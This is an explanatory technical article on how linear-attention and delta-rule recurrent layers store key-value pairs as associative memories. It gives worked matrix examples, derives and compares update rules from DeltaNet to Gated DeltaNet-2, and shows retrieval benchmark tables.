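# Recurrent hidden states as associative memories in linear-attention and delta-rule models

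## What does it mean to call a recurrent state an associative memory?

A recurrent language model reads text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and carries information from earlier tokens forward in a state of fixed size. In linear-attention and delta-rule models, which are recurrent, that state consists of matrices, often dozens in each layer. An associative memory stores content under an address and returns it when given that address or a similar one. When researchers call the state of these models an associative memory, they mean that each matrix holds pairs of vectors, a key (the address) and a value (the content), and that another vector, the query, retrieves the value whose key it resembles.

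In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a primer for neuroscientists, Irie and Gershman (2025) compare models by what each carries from one token to the next. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, adds a separate key and value to its memory with every token. A conventional recurrent network carries a vector of fixed length. A linear-attention model carries a matrix of fixed size, which, unlike a vector of activations, can act on another vector as a layer of weights does. Irie and Gershman therefore treat the entries of this matrix as fast weights, which change as the model reads its input, whereas slow weights are set during training and then stay fixed.

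### Storing two pairs in one matrix

At token $t$ the layer receives a vector $x_t$. Three trained matrices turn it into a key $k_t = W_k x_t$, a value $v_t = W_v x_t$ and a query $q_t = W_q x_t$. Keys and queries have $d_k$ entries and values have $d_v$. The layer has several heads, which run the same computation in parallel on smaller vectors. Each head has its own state $S_t$, a $d_v \times d_k$ matrix.

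A write is the change that one token makes to the state. In the basic case it adds the outer product $v_t k_t^\top$, the matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th entry of the value times the $b$-th entry of the key. The readout is the vector $S_t q_t$. For a state that holds a single pair, the readout is

$$(v\,k^\top)\,q = v\,(k^\top q),$$

which is the stored value, scaled by the dot product of key and query.

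Two pairs fit into a 2 × 2 matrix without disturbing each other if their keys are orthonormal, meaning that each key has length 1 and their dot product is 0. Take $k_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $k_2 = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$, with the values $v_1 = (1,\ 3)$ and $v_2 = (4,\ -1)$. The two writes add up to

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ 1.8 & 2.4\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-3.2 & 2.4\\ 0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-2.6 & 3.2\\ 2.6 & 1.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

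A query equal to $k_1$ gives $(-1.56 + 2.56,\ 1.56 + 1.44) = (1,\ 3)$, which is $v_1$. A query equal to $k_2$ gives $(2.08 + 1.92,\ -2.08 + 1.08) = (4,\ -1)$, which is $v_2$. Both queries return the stored values exactly, even though each key-value pair is spread over all four entries of $S$ and no entry of $S$ equals an entry of either value.

A query that lies between the keys returns a mixture of their values. The vector $(0,\ 1)$ has a dot product of 0.8 with $k_1$ and 0.6 with $k_2$, so its readout is $0.8\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2 = (3.2,\ 1.8)$. If the keys overlap, even a query equal to one of them returns some of the other key's value. This is called interference, and it limits how many pairs a state can usefully hold.

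The example also shows that different key-value pairs can produce the same state. A layer that wrote the value $(-2.6,\ 2.6)$ under the key $(1,\ 0)$ and the value $(3.2,\ 1.8)$ under the key $(0,\ 1)$ would end up with the same $S$. To identify which pairs were written, a researcher therefore needs more than the state, either the history of writes or some assumption about what the keys look like.

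When additive writes build a state, its readout is a sum of past values, each weighted by the match between its key and the query. This follows from algebra, so it holds even in an untrained network whose keys all point the same way and whose readouts are a useless blend. The associative-memory view becomes an empirical claim when we apply it to a trained model and expect queries to match particular keys and the retrieved values to affect the prediction of the next word.

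### From softmax attention to a running sum

The matrix above also falls out of the transformer's own attention formula after one substitution. Softmax attention computes the output for token $t$ as a weighted average of all values so far:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(k_j^\top q_t)\; v_j}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(k_j^\top q_t)}.$$

The usual formula also divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, but this doesn't affect the argument. The exponential turns each dot product into a positive weight, and the denominator makes the weights sum to one. Because the exponential is applied to the dot product of the query and key, the layer has to keep all the keys and compare each new query with every one.

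Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, observed that any non-negative measure of similarity could take the place of the exponential. They chose one that splits into a product, $\phi(k)^\top \phi(q)$, where $\phi$ is a feature map, a fixed function that turns a key or query into another vector. The numerator then allows a regrouping:

$$\sum_{j \le t} v_j \left(\phi(k_j)^\top \phi(q_t)\right) = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} v_j\, \phi(k_j)^\top\Big)\, \phi(q_t).$$

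The query does not depend on $j$, so it can leave the sum. What remains in the bracket is a matrix that involves no query at all, and the layer can build it as the text comes in. The same step works in the denominator, where the sum $z_t = \sum_{j \le t} \phi(k_j)$ is a vector. With $S_t$ for the matrix,

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\, \phi(k_t)^\top \quad\text{and}\quad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t),$$

and the layer computes its output from these two sums and the current query:

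$$o_t = \frac{S_t\, \phi(q_t)}{z_t^\top \phi(q_t)}.$$

Katharopoulos and colleagues write the state the other way round, as a sum of $\phi(k_j)\, v_j^\top$, and put the query on the left; the content is the same. If $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged and the denominator goes, the result is the bare form of linear attention:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\, k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t.$$

The regrouping is exact, so only the choice of similarity changes the layer's behaviour. Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that the exponential's feature map has infinitely many dimensions, so no finite matrix reproduces softmax attention this way. A polynomial similarity of degree 2 has a finite map with about $d_k^2$ features, which saves computation only when the text has more than about $d_k^2$ tokens. For their experiments, they used a function that takes much less computation, which maps each entry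 $x$ to $x + 1$ if it is positive and to $e^x$ otherwise.

One drawback of the substitution is that a longer query no longer sharpens attention, as the 2 × 2 example shows. The query $(0,\ 1)$ matches the two keys with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Softmax attention gives the better match a weight of 0.55, but a query twenty times as long raises that weight to 0.98, so a trained transformer can make its attention arbitrarily sharp by using longer queries or keys. In bare linear attention, a longer query lengthens the readout but keeps the two values in a 4 to 3 proportion.

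Softmax attention over $N$ tokens takes computation proportional to $N^2$, while linear attention takes computation proportional to $N$, with the same amount for each new token. For one head with keys and values of 128 entries, the linear-attention state has 16,384 numbers. A softmax head of the same dimensions stores 256 numbers per token, so it reaches that size after 64 tokens and then keeps growing. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported generation up to 4,000 times faster than a standard transformer on very long sequences, with similar quality, in tests on image generation and speech recognition. Neither task requires much exact recall from thousands of tokens earlier, which is where a fixed-size state should have the most trouble.

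### Why later models drop the normaliser

The denominator $z_t^\top \phi(q_t)$, called the normaliser, keeps the output a weighted average of the stored values regardless of how many tokens have come in, provided the weights are never negative. That requirement is a drawback for a memory. In the feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues, every feature is strictly positive, so every key has a positive dot product with every query, and no two keys can be orthogonal.

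Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out two further problems. First, $z_t$ accumulates positive numbers, so it grows with every step, which can make the computation unstable. Second, the normaliser fits badly with the delta rule, the update they proposed, because it fails to balance removing old content against adding new content. The delta rule writes only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key. They instead divided each key and each query by the sum of its own entries after the feature map. In their language-modelling experiments, the model did not need the old normaliser in addition to this.

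Current designs still normalize the vectors before they enter the recurrence, but they measure size differently. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a technical report on a recent model from Alibaba, describes a layer that first rescales every query and key to length 1. Negative entries then cause no problem, and keys can be orthogonal or even opposite.

A second reason the normaliser has become superfluous is that most current layers apply RMSNorm to the readout. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies learned scales. The normaliser is a single positive number for each head and token, so dividing the readout by it beforehand does not change the result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. Ignoring that constant, RMSNorm maps the readouts $(1,\ 3)$ and $(10,\ 30)$ to the same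 vector.

### From correlation matrices to fast weights

Summing outer products is much older than the transformer. Schlag and colleagues trace the idea from Donald Hebb's informal learning rule (1949) through Karl Steinbuch's work in the early 1960s and Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memory (1972) to John Hopfield's networks (1982). Kohonen's memory stores associations between given patterns as a sum of outer products. In these systems the designer supplied both the patterns and the rule that linked them, so the system did not learn which patterns would make good addresses. Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations (1990) used the same algebra to bind "fillers" to "roles" in symbolic structures. Schlag and colleagues identify roles with keys and fillers with values, and adopt his results on crosstalk between stored items.

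A separate line of work asked whether a network's weights could change while it runs. Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that effective connection strengths combine a slow part and a fast, context-dependent part, and Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut studied networks in 1987 with two sets of weights that learn at different speeds. Jürgen Schmidhuber joined the two lines in 1991 and 1992. His design has a slow network that, for each input $x_t$, computes two vectors $a_t$ and $b_t$, adds their outer product to the weights of a fast network, and then runs the fast network on the input:

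$$S_t = \sigma\!\left(S_{t-1} + a_t\, b_t^\top\right), \qquad y_t = S_t\, x_t.$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation function. Gradient descent trains the slow network, so the system learns what to store and under which address. According to Schlag and colleagues, no earlier network had learned by gradient descent to compute the changes in another network's fast weights. Schmidhuber is one of the three and has a stake in this claim, but the equations are not in dispute.

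The equations for linear attention are almost the same. If $a_t$ is the value $v_t$, $b_t$ is the key $k_t$, $\sigma$ is the identity, and the state is read with a trained projection $q_t$ of $x_t$ instead of $x_t$ itself, the update becomes $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ and the readout becomes $S_t q_t$. Jimmy Ba and colleagues pointed out a relation between fast weights and attention in 2016. Katharopoulos and colleagues wrote the transformer as a recurrent network in 2020, but did not link it to associative memories. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues showed that the fast-weight construction and linear attention are the same apart from the normaliser.

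They drew two consequences from it. Keys with $d_k$ entries allow at most $d_k$ mutually orthogonal addresses, so the associations stored from a long text must eventually interfere with each other. And a rule that only adds to the state cannot correct an association it stored earlier, so they turned to the delta rule. Viewing linear attention only as a faster approximation of softmax attention would hardly suggest either consequence, and the two are the best argument for taking the older vocabulary seriously.

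### From the residual stream to the next word

A readout is still several steps away from a prediction. A language model keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back to it. A current delta-rule layer does the following at token $t$:

1. The layer normalises the residual vector and projects it to a query, a key and a value for each head.
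2. A short convolution, a filter over the last few tokens, mixes each of these with its recent predecessors. The layer then rescales queries and keys to length 1. The Qwen3.8-Next report describes both operations.
3. The layer updates the state $S_t$ and computes the readout $r_t = S_t q_t$ for each head.
4. RMSNorm rescales the readout, and an output gate $g_t$, a vector that the layer computes from the same token, multiplies it entry by entry.
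5. An output projection $W_O$ combines the heads and returns a vector as wide as the residual stream, which the layer adds to it.

For the heads taken together, steps 4 and 5 amount to

$$h_t \;\leftarrow\; h_t + W_O\left[\, g_t \odot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(S_t q_t)\,\right],$$

where $h_t$ is the residual vector and $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. A feed-forward block follows, then the next layer. After the last layer, the unembedding, a final matrix, turns the residual vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

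The short convolution is small but important to the memory because it lets a token's key include information from the tokens just before it. If a text contains "Anna 7" and the model should later answer "7" to "Anna", the layer has to store a value from "7" under a key from "Anna". In the equations without the convolution, the key and the value both come from one token's vector $x_t$, which in the first layer contains nothing about the previous token. The convolution lets the key at "7" carry information from "Anna". Above the first layer, $x_t$ already reflects the context, so earlier layers can also provide this information, and a token's key rarely depends on that token alone.

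RMSNorm discards the readout's length and keeps its direction. If a state held only one key-value pair, a query that barely matched the key would therefore produce the same normalised output as a perfect match. With more pairs, successful retrieval depends on how strongly one value stands out from everything else the query retrieves.

For one token at a time the path can still be written as a linear one. Hold the gate and the scaling factors at the values they take on that token, and collect them in a diagonal matrix $D_t$. With purely additive writes, the pair stored at token $j$ then adds

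$$u_w^\top\, W_O\, D_t\, v_j\,(k_j^\top q_t)$$

to the score of vocabulary token $w$, where $u_w$ is that token's row of the unembedding and $W_O$ stands for the columns that belong to the head in question. (The scaling in the model's final normalisation can go into $u_w$.) The formula covers the direct route only. Later layers also read what this layer added and may transform it beyond recognition, so a stored value need not resemble any word, even if it is decisive for the answer.

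### Which released models use such layers

Layers of this kind have moved from research prototypes into some of the largest models with public weights, nearly always combined with attention. Alibaba's Qwen group builds its models from a repeating block of three Gated DeltaNet layers (delta-rule layers with a gate that lets old content decay) and one attention layer. Qwen lists twelve of these blocks for Qwen3-Next. Its model cards for Qwen3.5 list eight for the 9-billion-parameter version and fifteen for the largest. Qwen3.6 has the same architecture as Qwen3.5, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* documentation. The Qwen3.8-Next design also has one attention layer in every four.

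The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses a variant with finer gating, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). It introduced KDA in *Kimi Linear*, a model with three KDA layers for each layer of full attention. The company claims that this mixture cuts the memory for stored keys and values by up to 75%, as expected when three in four layers no longer store any. It then used the same design in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose layer counts are in the *Kimi K3* model card. The successor, K3.1 Pro, changed the attention layers but kept every KDA layer, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, also combines linear with sparse attention (attention to a selected subset of tokens) in *GLM-5.3-Flash*, whose layer counts are in Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.

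| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Recurrent share | Layer counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 | 75% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 Gated DeltaNet | 8 | 75% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 75% | Qwen |
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 | 74% | Moonshot AI |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 KDA | 11 | 76% | Raschka |

The list leaves out at least one prominent model. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026 only through its own interface, and TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) found neither weights nor a technical report, so outsiders cannot tell what kinds of layers it uses.

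We can also estimate from the cards how much such a state holds. Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-9B has 32 value heads and 16 heads for queries and keys, so two value heads share each key. The vectors in each head have 128 entries, so each value head stores a 128-by-128 matrix. That makes 524,288 numbers per layer and about 12.6 million in the whole model, regardless of how many tokens have been processed.

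The associative-memory view is hard to test in models that mix recurrent and attention layers. When a Qwen or Kimi model repeats a phone number from the first page of its input, it may have retrieved the number from an attention layer, which still stores every key and value, without any help from its recurrent states. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that a Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat a pure transformer on eight of nine selected benchmarks, but adds that such comparisons do not isolate the component responsible. It also calls the periodic attention layers particularly important for long contexts. RWKV-7, from the open-source RWKV project, allows a clearer test. It has no attention layers with a growing store of keys and values, so anything it recalls from far back in a text must have passed through its fixed-size states.

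## What does each update rule write, and what does it erase?

Each token changes the state in two ways, by altering the content already there and by adding something new. Apart from the normaliser, the update rules of linear-attention and delta-rule models all have the form

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,A_t + \tilde v_t\,\tilde k_t^\top .$$

The $d_k \times d_k$ transition matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state remains. The outer product adds the content $\tilde v_t$ under the address $\tilde k_t$. In plain linear attention, $A_t$ is the identity matrix, so the update erases nothing.

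The first RWKV model to fit this form is RWKV-5. As Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, show in their overview of recurrent models, RWKV-4 carries a vector from token to token:

$$s_t = e^{-w} \odot s_{t-1} + e^{k_t} \odot v_t .$$

Each entry of the key only weights the matching entry of the value. The update doesn't form an outer product, so the state has no separate addresses for a query to select between.

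### The rules side by side

The table uses three kinds of gate. The decay gate $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole state. Some models use a separate decay factor for each entry of the key, and $D_t$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors. The write strength $\beta_t$ is the fraction of the write error, $v_t - S_{t-1}k_t$, that the delta rule writes. Most of the equations follow Peng and colleagues. The rows for Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2 follow *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026), which stores the transpose of $S$ and therefore prints the factors in the opposite order from the table.

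| Rule | Model | Update | Old content it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Bare linear attention | $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | None |
| Constant decay | RetNet | $S_t = \alpha S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | The same share of everything, at every token |
| Constant decay per key entry | RWKV-5 | $S_t = S_{t-1} D + v_t k_t^\top$ | A fixed share of each column |
| Token-dependent decay | Mamba-2 | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | The same share of everything, varying by token |
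| Token-dependent decay per key entry | Gated linear attention, RWKV-6 | $S_t = S_{t-1} D_t + v_t k_t^\top$ | A varying share of each column |
| Delta rule | DeltaNet | $S_t = S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | Content along the current key |
| Delta rule with decay | Gated DeltaNet | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | A share of everything, plus content along the key |
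| Delta rule with decay per key entry | Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | $S_t = S_{t-1} D_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | A share of each column, plus content along the key |
| Delta rule with two keys | RWKV-7 | $S_t = S_{t-1}\big(D_t - \kappa_t (a_t \odot \kappa_t)^\top\big) + v_t \tilde k_t^\top$ | A share of each column, plus content read at a removal key $\kappa_t$ |
| Separate erase and write gates | Gated DeltaNet-2 | $S_t = S_{t-1} D_t \big(I - (b_t \odot k_t) k_t^\top\big) + (w_t \odot v_t) k_t^\top$ | A share of each column, plus content read at a gated key |

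Many of these rules are special cases of others. Gated DeltaNet-2 becomes KDA if every entry of $b_t$ and $w_t$ equals the same number $\beta_t$. KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet if all its decay factors are equal, and DeltaNet if they all equal 1. Gated DeltaNet-2 becomes gated linear attention if every entry of $b_t$ is 0 and every entry of $w_t$ is 1.

### Two derivations of the delta rule

The first derivation treats the state as a small linear model that should return $v$ when given $k$. Its squared error on the current pair is

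$$L(S) = \tfrac12 \lVert S k - v \rVert^2 = \tfrac12 \sum_a \Big(\sum_b S_{ab} k_b - v_a\Big)^2 .$$

The derivative with respect to the entry $S_{ab}$ is $(Sk - v)_a\, k_b$, so the gradient is the matrix $(Sk - v)\,k^\top$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\beta$, starting from the old state, gives

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

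The last bracket is the write error. Multiplying out gives the delta-rule row of the table. Peng and colleagues call the write strength an in-context learning rate because it sets the size of the learning step the layer takes as it processes the input.

Addition is also a gradient step, but on the loss $-v^\top S k$. The gradient with respect to $S$ is $-v k^\top$, so a step of size 1 adds $v k^\top$ to the state. This loss falls without limit as the readout $Sk$ grows in the direction of $v$, so if the same pair arrives ten times, addition stores it at ten times its strength. The delta rule stops updating for that pair once the readout equals the value, because the squared error is then zero.

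Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, derive the same rule as an edit to a memory. The layer first reads the value stored under the current key, then mixes it with the new one, and finally exchanges the old value for the mixture:

$$v^{\text{old}}_t = S_{t-1} k_t, \qquad v^{\text{new}}_t = \beta_t v_t + (1-\beta_t)\, v^{\text{old}}_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} - v^{\text{old}}_t k_t^\top + v^{\text{new}}_t k_t^\top .$$

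The difference $v^{\text{new}}_t - v^{\text{old}}_t$ equals $\beta_t (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)$, so this is the same update as the gradient step.

The exchange works exactly only if the key has the right length. Reading the new state with the key just written gives

$$S_t k_t = \big(1 - \beta_t \lVert k_t \rVert^2\big)\, S_{t-1} k_t + \beta_t \lVert k_t \rVert^2\, v_t .$$

If the key has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, the first term vanishes and the readout is $v_t$, whatever the state contained before. A key of length 2 would give a readout of $4v_t - 3v^{\text{old}}_t$, which triples the error. A key of length 0.5 would leave three quarters of the old readout. This is one reason current layers rescale their keys to length 1.

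With a unit key $k$ and $\beta_t = 1$, the delta rule also makes the smallest change to the state that achieves exact retrieval, as measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). Any matrix that changes the readout for $k$ by a vector $e$ must have a norm of at least $\lVert e \rVert$, and the delta rule's update, $e\,k^\top$, has exactly this norm.

Trained layers only approach this ideal case. In the DeltaNet of Yang and colleagues, a sigmoid keeps $\beta_t$ strictly between 0 and 1, so some of the old value always remains. The ideal case also requires the query to equal the key, but different trained matrices produce the two.

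### Writing twice to the same key

Overwriting a value is the simplest way to see how the rules differ. In this example, the state starts empty, and we write the value 1 and then the value −1 under the same unit key. Because the values are scalars, the readout for this key is a number $r$. Writing a value $v$ changes $r$ to $r + v$ under addition, $\alpha r + v$ under decay, and $(1-\beta) r + \beta v$ under the delta rule.

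| Rule | Readout after writing 1 | Readout after writing −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 | 0 |
| Decay, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1 | −0.5 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | −1 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Delta rule with decay, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ | 0.5 | −0.375 |

Under addition, the two values cancel, leaving the state as it was before both writes. Only the delta rule with full write strength returns the latest value. At $\beta = 0.5$, its readout is further from −1 than decay's, because the lower write strength weakens the new value as well as the old one.

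The decay result of −0.5 is twice the delta-rule result of −0.25, and this ratio stays the same for any number of writes to one key from an empty state. If $\alpha = 1 - \beta$, the two rules weight past values in the same proportions and differ only by the overall factor $\beta$. RMSNorm removes that factor, so a decay layer and a delta-rule layer produce the same normalised output if the state holds nothing else, and a test that only overwrites one key cannot distinguish them.

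The example also shows that the delta rule stores something other than the token's own value. Yang and colleagues prove that a DeltaNet state is still a plain sum of outer products,

$$S_t = \sum_{i \le t} u_i k_i^\top, \qquad u_i = \beta_i\,(v_i - S_{i-1}k_i).$$

With $\beta = 1$, the two stored vectors in the example are 1 and −2, which sum to −1. The second token has value −1 but writes −2 because its update also cancels the earlier 1. The contribution of token $i$ therefore equals $v_i$ only if the old readout for that key was zero. Otherwise, $v_i$ appears only when a query sums all the contributions.

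### What decay removes and what the delta rule removes

The two kinds of forgetting differ once the state holds more than one key, because a scalar decay gate shrinks every stored pair by the same factor. At a constant $\alpha = 0.99$, half of an old write remains after 69 tokens, whether or not a later token has made it obsolete. Peng and colleagues call decay "a blunt tool" because it cannot remove only the values stored under particular keys.

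Scalar decay by itself changes only the length of each readout, so it has no visible effect when RMSNorm follows. It matters only when later writes follow, because they enter at full strength and outweigh the older ones.

Decay per key entry is more selective, but it selects columns of the state, and a stored pair usually occupies several columns. Consider the state

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}-2.6 & 3.2\\ 2.6 & 1.8\end{pmatrix}$$

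from the earlier example, which holds $v_1 = (1,\ 3)$ under $k_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $v_2 = (4,\ -1)$ under $k_2 = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$. Suppose the first pair has become obsolete, and the layer sets the first column to zero. The query $k_1$ then returns $(2.56,\ 1.44)$, which is $0.64\,v_1 + 0.48\,v_2$, so most of the obsolete value is still there and part of the other value has joined it. The query $k_2$ returns $(1.92,\ 1.08)$. This is a multiple of the same vector, so after RMSNorm the two queries can no longer be told apart.

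The delta rule can remove the first pair without affecting the second. Writing the value $(0,\ 0)$ under $k_1$ with $\beta = 1$ changes the readout for $k_1$ to zero, while $k_2$ still returns $(4,\ -1)$. In general, the factor $I - \beta k k^\top$ leaves every vector orthogonal to $k$ unchanged, so the readout for any such query stays the same. The step changes only the content stored along $k$, which includes part of any other pair whose key overlaps with $k$.

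Each delta-rule step can empty at most one direction, so clearing the whole state is slow. If a head's keys have 128 dimensions and its state uses all of them, the delta rule alone needs at least 128 tokens to empty it. A scalar decay gate close to 0 does the same in one token, for instance when a new document begins. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes Gated DeltaNet, which combines the two, as a trade-off in which the layer gains a way to clear its memory but loses some of DeltaNet's strict selectivity.

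How quickly decay can clear a state depends on the design. Peng and colleagues restrict each decay factor in RWKV-7 to between about 0.545 and 1 to keep training more stable. Decay alone therefore takes at least eight tokens to bring old content below 1% of its former size.

Decay per key entry turns a stored pair $v k^\top$ into $v\,(D k)^\top$, which changes the pair's address as well as its strength. If the diagonal entries of $D$ are 0.5 and 1, the key $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ becomes $(0.3,\ 0.8)$. After many tokens, the slowly decaying entries dominate the address. In gated linear attention, KDA and the RWKV models from RWKV-5 onwards, the addresses in the state therefore differ somewhat from the keys computed at writing time. A model can use this by assigning short-lived content to entries that decay fast and lasting content to entries that decay slowly.

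### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In Gated DeltaNet and KDA, $\beta_t$ controls both how much old content the layer removes and how much new content it writes. To remove an old value completely, the layer must write the new one at full strength. Hatamizadeh and colleagues replace $\beta_t$ with two vectors, an erase gate $b_t$ with one entry per key entry and a write gate $w_t$ with one entry per value entry. The update then has three steps:

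$$\bar S_t = S_{t-1} D_t, \qquad r_t = \bar S_t\,(b_t \odot k_t), \qquad S_t = \bar S_t + (w_t \odot v_t - r_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The layer decays the state, reads the old content with the key gated by $b_t$, subtracts that content from the value gated by $w_t$, and writes the difference. If every entry of $b_t$ is 1 and every entry of $w_t$ is 0, the layer deletes what it has stored under the key and writes nothing new. A KDA layer can do this only if the token's value is zero.

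The gates between these extremes are harder to interpret as edits of single associations. Reading the new state with the key just written gives

$$S_t k_t = \bar S_t\big((1-b_t)\odot k_t\big) + w_t \odot v_t .$$

In the two-pair example without decay, an erase gate of $(1,\ 0)$ and a write gate of zero leave the readout for $k_1$ at $(2.56,\ 1.44)$, the same mixture as after setting the first column to zero. Unlike zeroing the column, this leaves the readout for $k_2$ unchanged at $(4,\ -1)$. The erase gate distorts the address the layer uses to read old content, so it is useful only if training has given the individual key entries some separate meaning.

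The first derivation of the delta rule also no longer applies when the gates are unequal. The layer then computes the error from one vector and writes it under another, so the update is not a gradient step on the squared error for the current pair. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give a local objective that their update minimises, but it treats the error as fixed. Any rule that adds an outer product with $k_t$ to a decayed state minimises an objective of this kind, so the objective gives no independent reason to prefer their rule.

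RWKV-7 separates erasing from writing differently, by deriving two keys from one key vector. It multiplies the vector entry by entry with learned factors and rescales the result to length 1 to get the removal key. To get the replacement key, under which it writes the new value, it multiplies the same vector by a second set of factors that also depends on the token's learning rates $a_t$. Peng and colleagues report that the factors for the removal key range from about −5.3 to 9.4 in practice, so the two keys can point in quite different directions. The gate also acts at a different point than in Gated DeltaNet-2. RWKV-7 reads the old content at the ungated removal key, then subtracts it under a gated version of that key.

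All these rules compute the erase direction from the key of the current token. Suppose a text first states that Anna lives in Paris, and a layer stores "Paris" under "Anna" and "Anna" under "Paris". When the text later states that Anna has moved to Rome, a write under "Anna" can replace the first pair, but the second pair, which is now obsolete, is stored under "Paris". *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) points out that the gates of Gated DeltaNet-2 can weaken certain key entries but cannot selectively remove the obsolete pair before the layer writes elsewhere. The paper therefore uses separate vectors for the erase and write addresses. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) makes the same observation about Gated DeltaNet-2 and proposes a second erase direction.

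### Does finer erasing improve retrieval?

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The comparison below covers their versions without attention layers, which had to retrieve information from their recurrent states. The main state in each layer held 262,144 numbers for every update rule.

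In most of the tests, the model must retrieve a fact, the "needle", from a long text. In the single-needle tests, from easiest to hardest, the needle is a passkey, then a number, then a value with more information. In the multi-key test, the text contains several key-value pairs, and the model must return the value for one of them. The last row averages six tasks based on real material, such as extracting facts from web pages and answering questions about a passage.

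| Test | Text length | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | KDA | Gated DeltaNet-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 8K | 55.8% | 97.6% | 70.6% | 97.8% |
| Number | 4K | 62.6% | 87.2% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Number | 8K | 21.0% | 32.0% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| Hardest single needle | 1K | 59.2% | 89.8% | 77.4% | 92.0% |
| Hardest single needle | 2K | 38.6% | 54.2% | 63.2% | 89.8% |
| Hardest single needle | 4K | 14.4% | 60.6% | 26.2% | 31.8% |
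| Multi-key | 1K | 29.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Multi-key | 2K | 21.2% | 37.0% | 44.2% | 51.4% |
| Multi-key | 4K | 21.4% | 27.8% | 28.0% | 37.8% |
| Average of six real tasks | up to 2K | 26.8% | 28.1% | 28.7% | 29.9% |

Gated DeltaNet-2 beats Gated DeltaNet at every length of the multi-key test, by 10 to 15 percentage points. This test bears most directly on the question because a layer has to keep several associations apart. The clearest exception to this advantage is the hardest single-needle test at 4K, where Gated DeltaNet scores 60.6% and Gated DeltaNet-2 scores 31.8%. Gated DeltaNet also does better on two of the six real tasks, the question-answering sets Natural Questions (20.2% against 19.6%) and DROP (19.7% against 17.9%).

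The scores for the hardest needle look erratic. Gated DeltaNet does better at 4K than at 2K, although the longer text should be harder, while Gated DeltaNet-2 loses 58 points between the same lengths. Each cell comes from a single trained model, so a gap of a few points in one cell is weak evidence of a real difference. The average over the six real tasks seems more stable. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet-2 three times from different random starting points, this average had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If Gated DeltaNet varies similarly, its deficit of 1.8 points is too large to be due to chance.

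Gated DeltaNet-2 differs from Gated DeltaNet in its decay as well as in its erase and write gates, so the direct comparison cannot show which change helps. KDA has the finer decay but keeps the single write strength. It does not clearly beat Gated DeltaNet, and on the passkey test at 8K it falls 27 points behind, so decay per key entry is unlikely to explain the gains. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also changed one part of Gated DeltaNet-2 at a time and kept the number of parameters fixed:

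| Version of Gated DeltaNet-2 | Number, 4K | Hardest single needle, 2K | Multi-key, 4K | Six real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 93.0% | 89.8% | 37.8% | 29.9% |
| One write strength for all value entries | 92.1% | 84.6% | 35.2% | 29.5% |
| One erase strength for all key entries | 90.6% | 71.4% | 30.6% | 28.9% |
| Same vector for erasing and writing | 91.8% | 85.2% | 35.1% | 29.5% |
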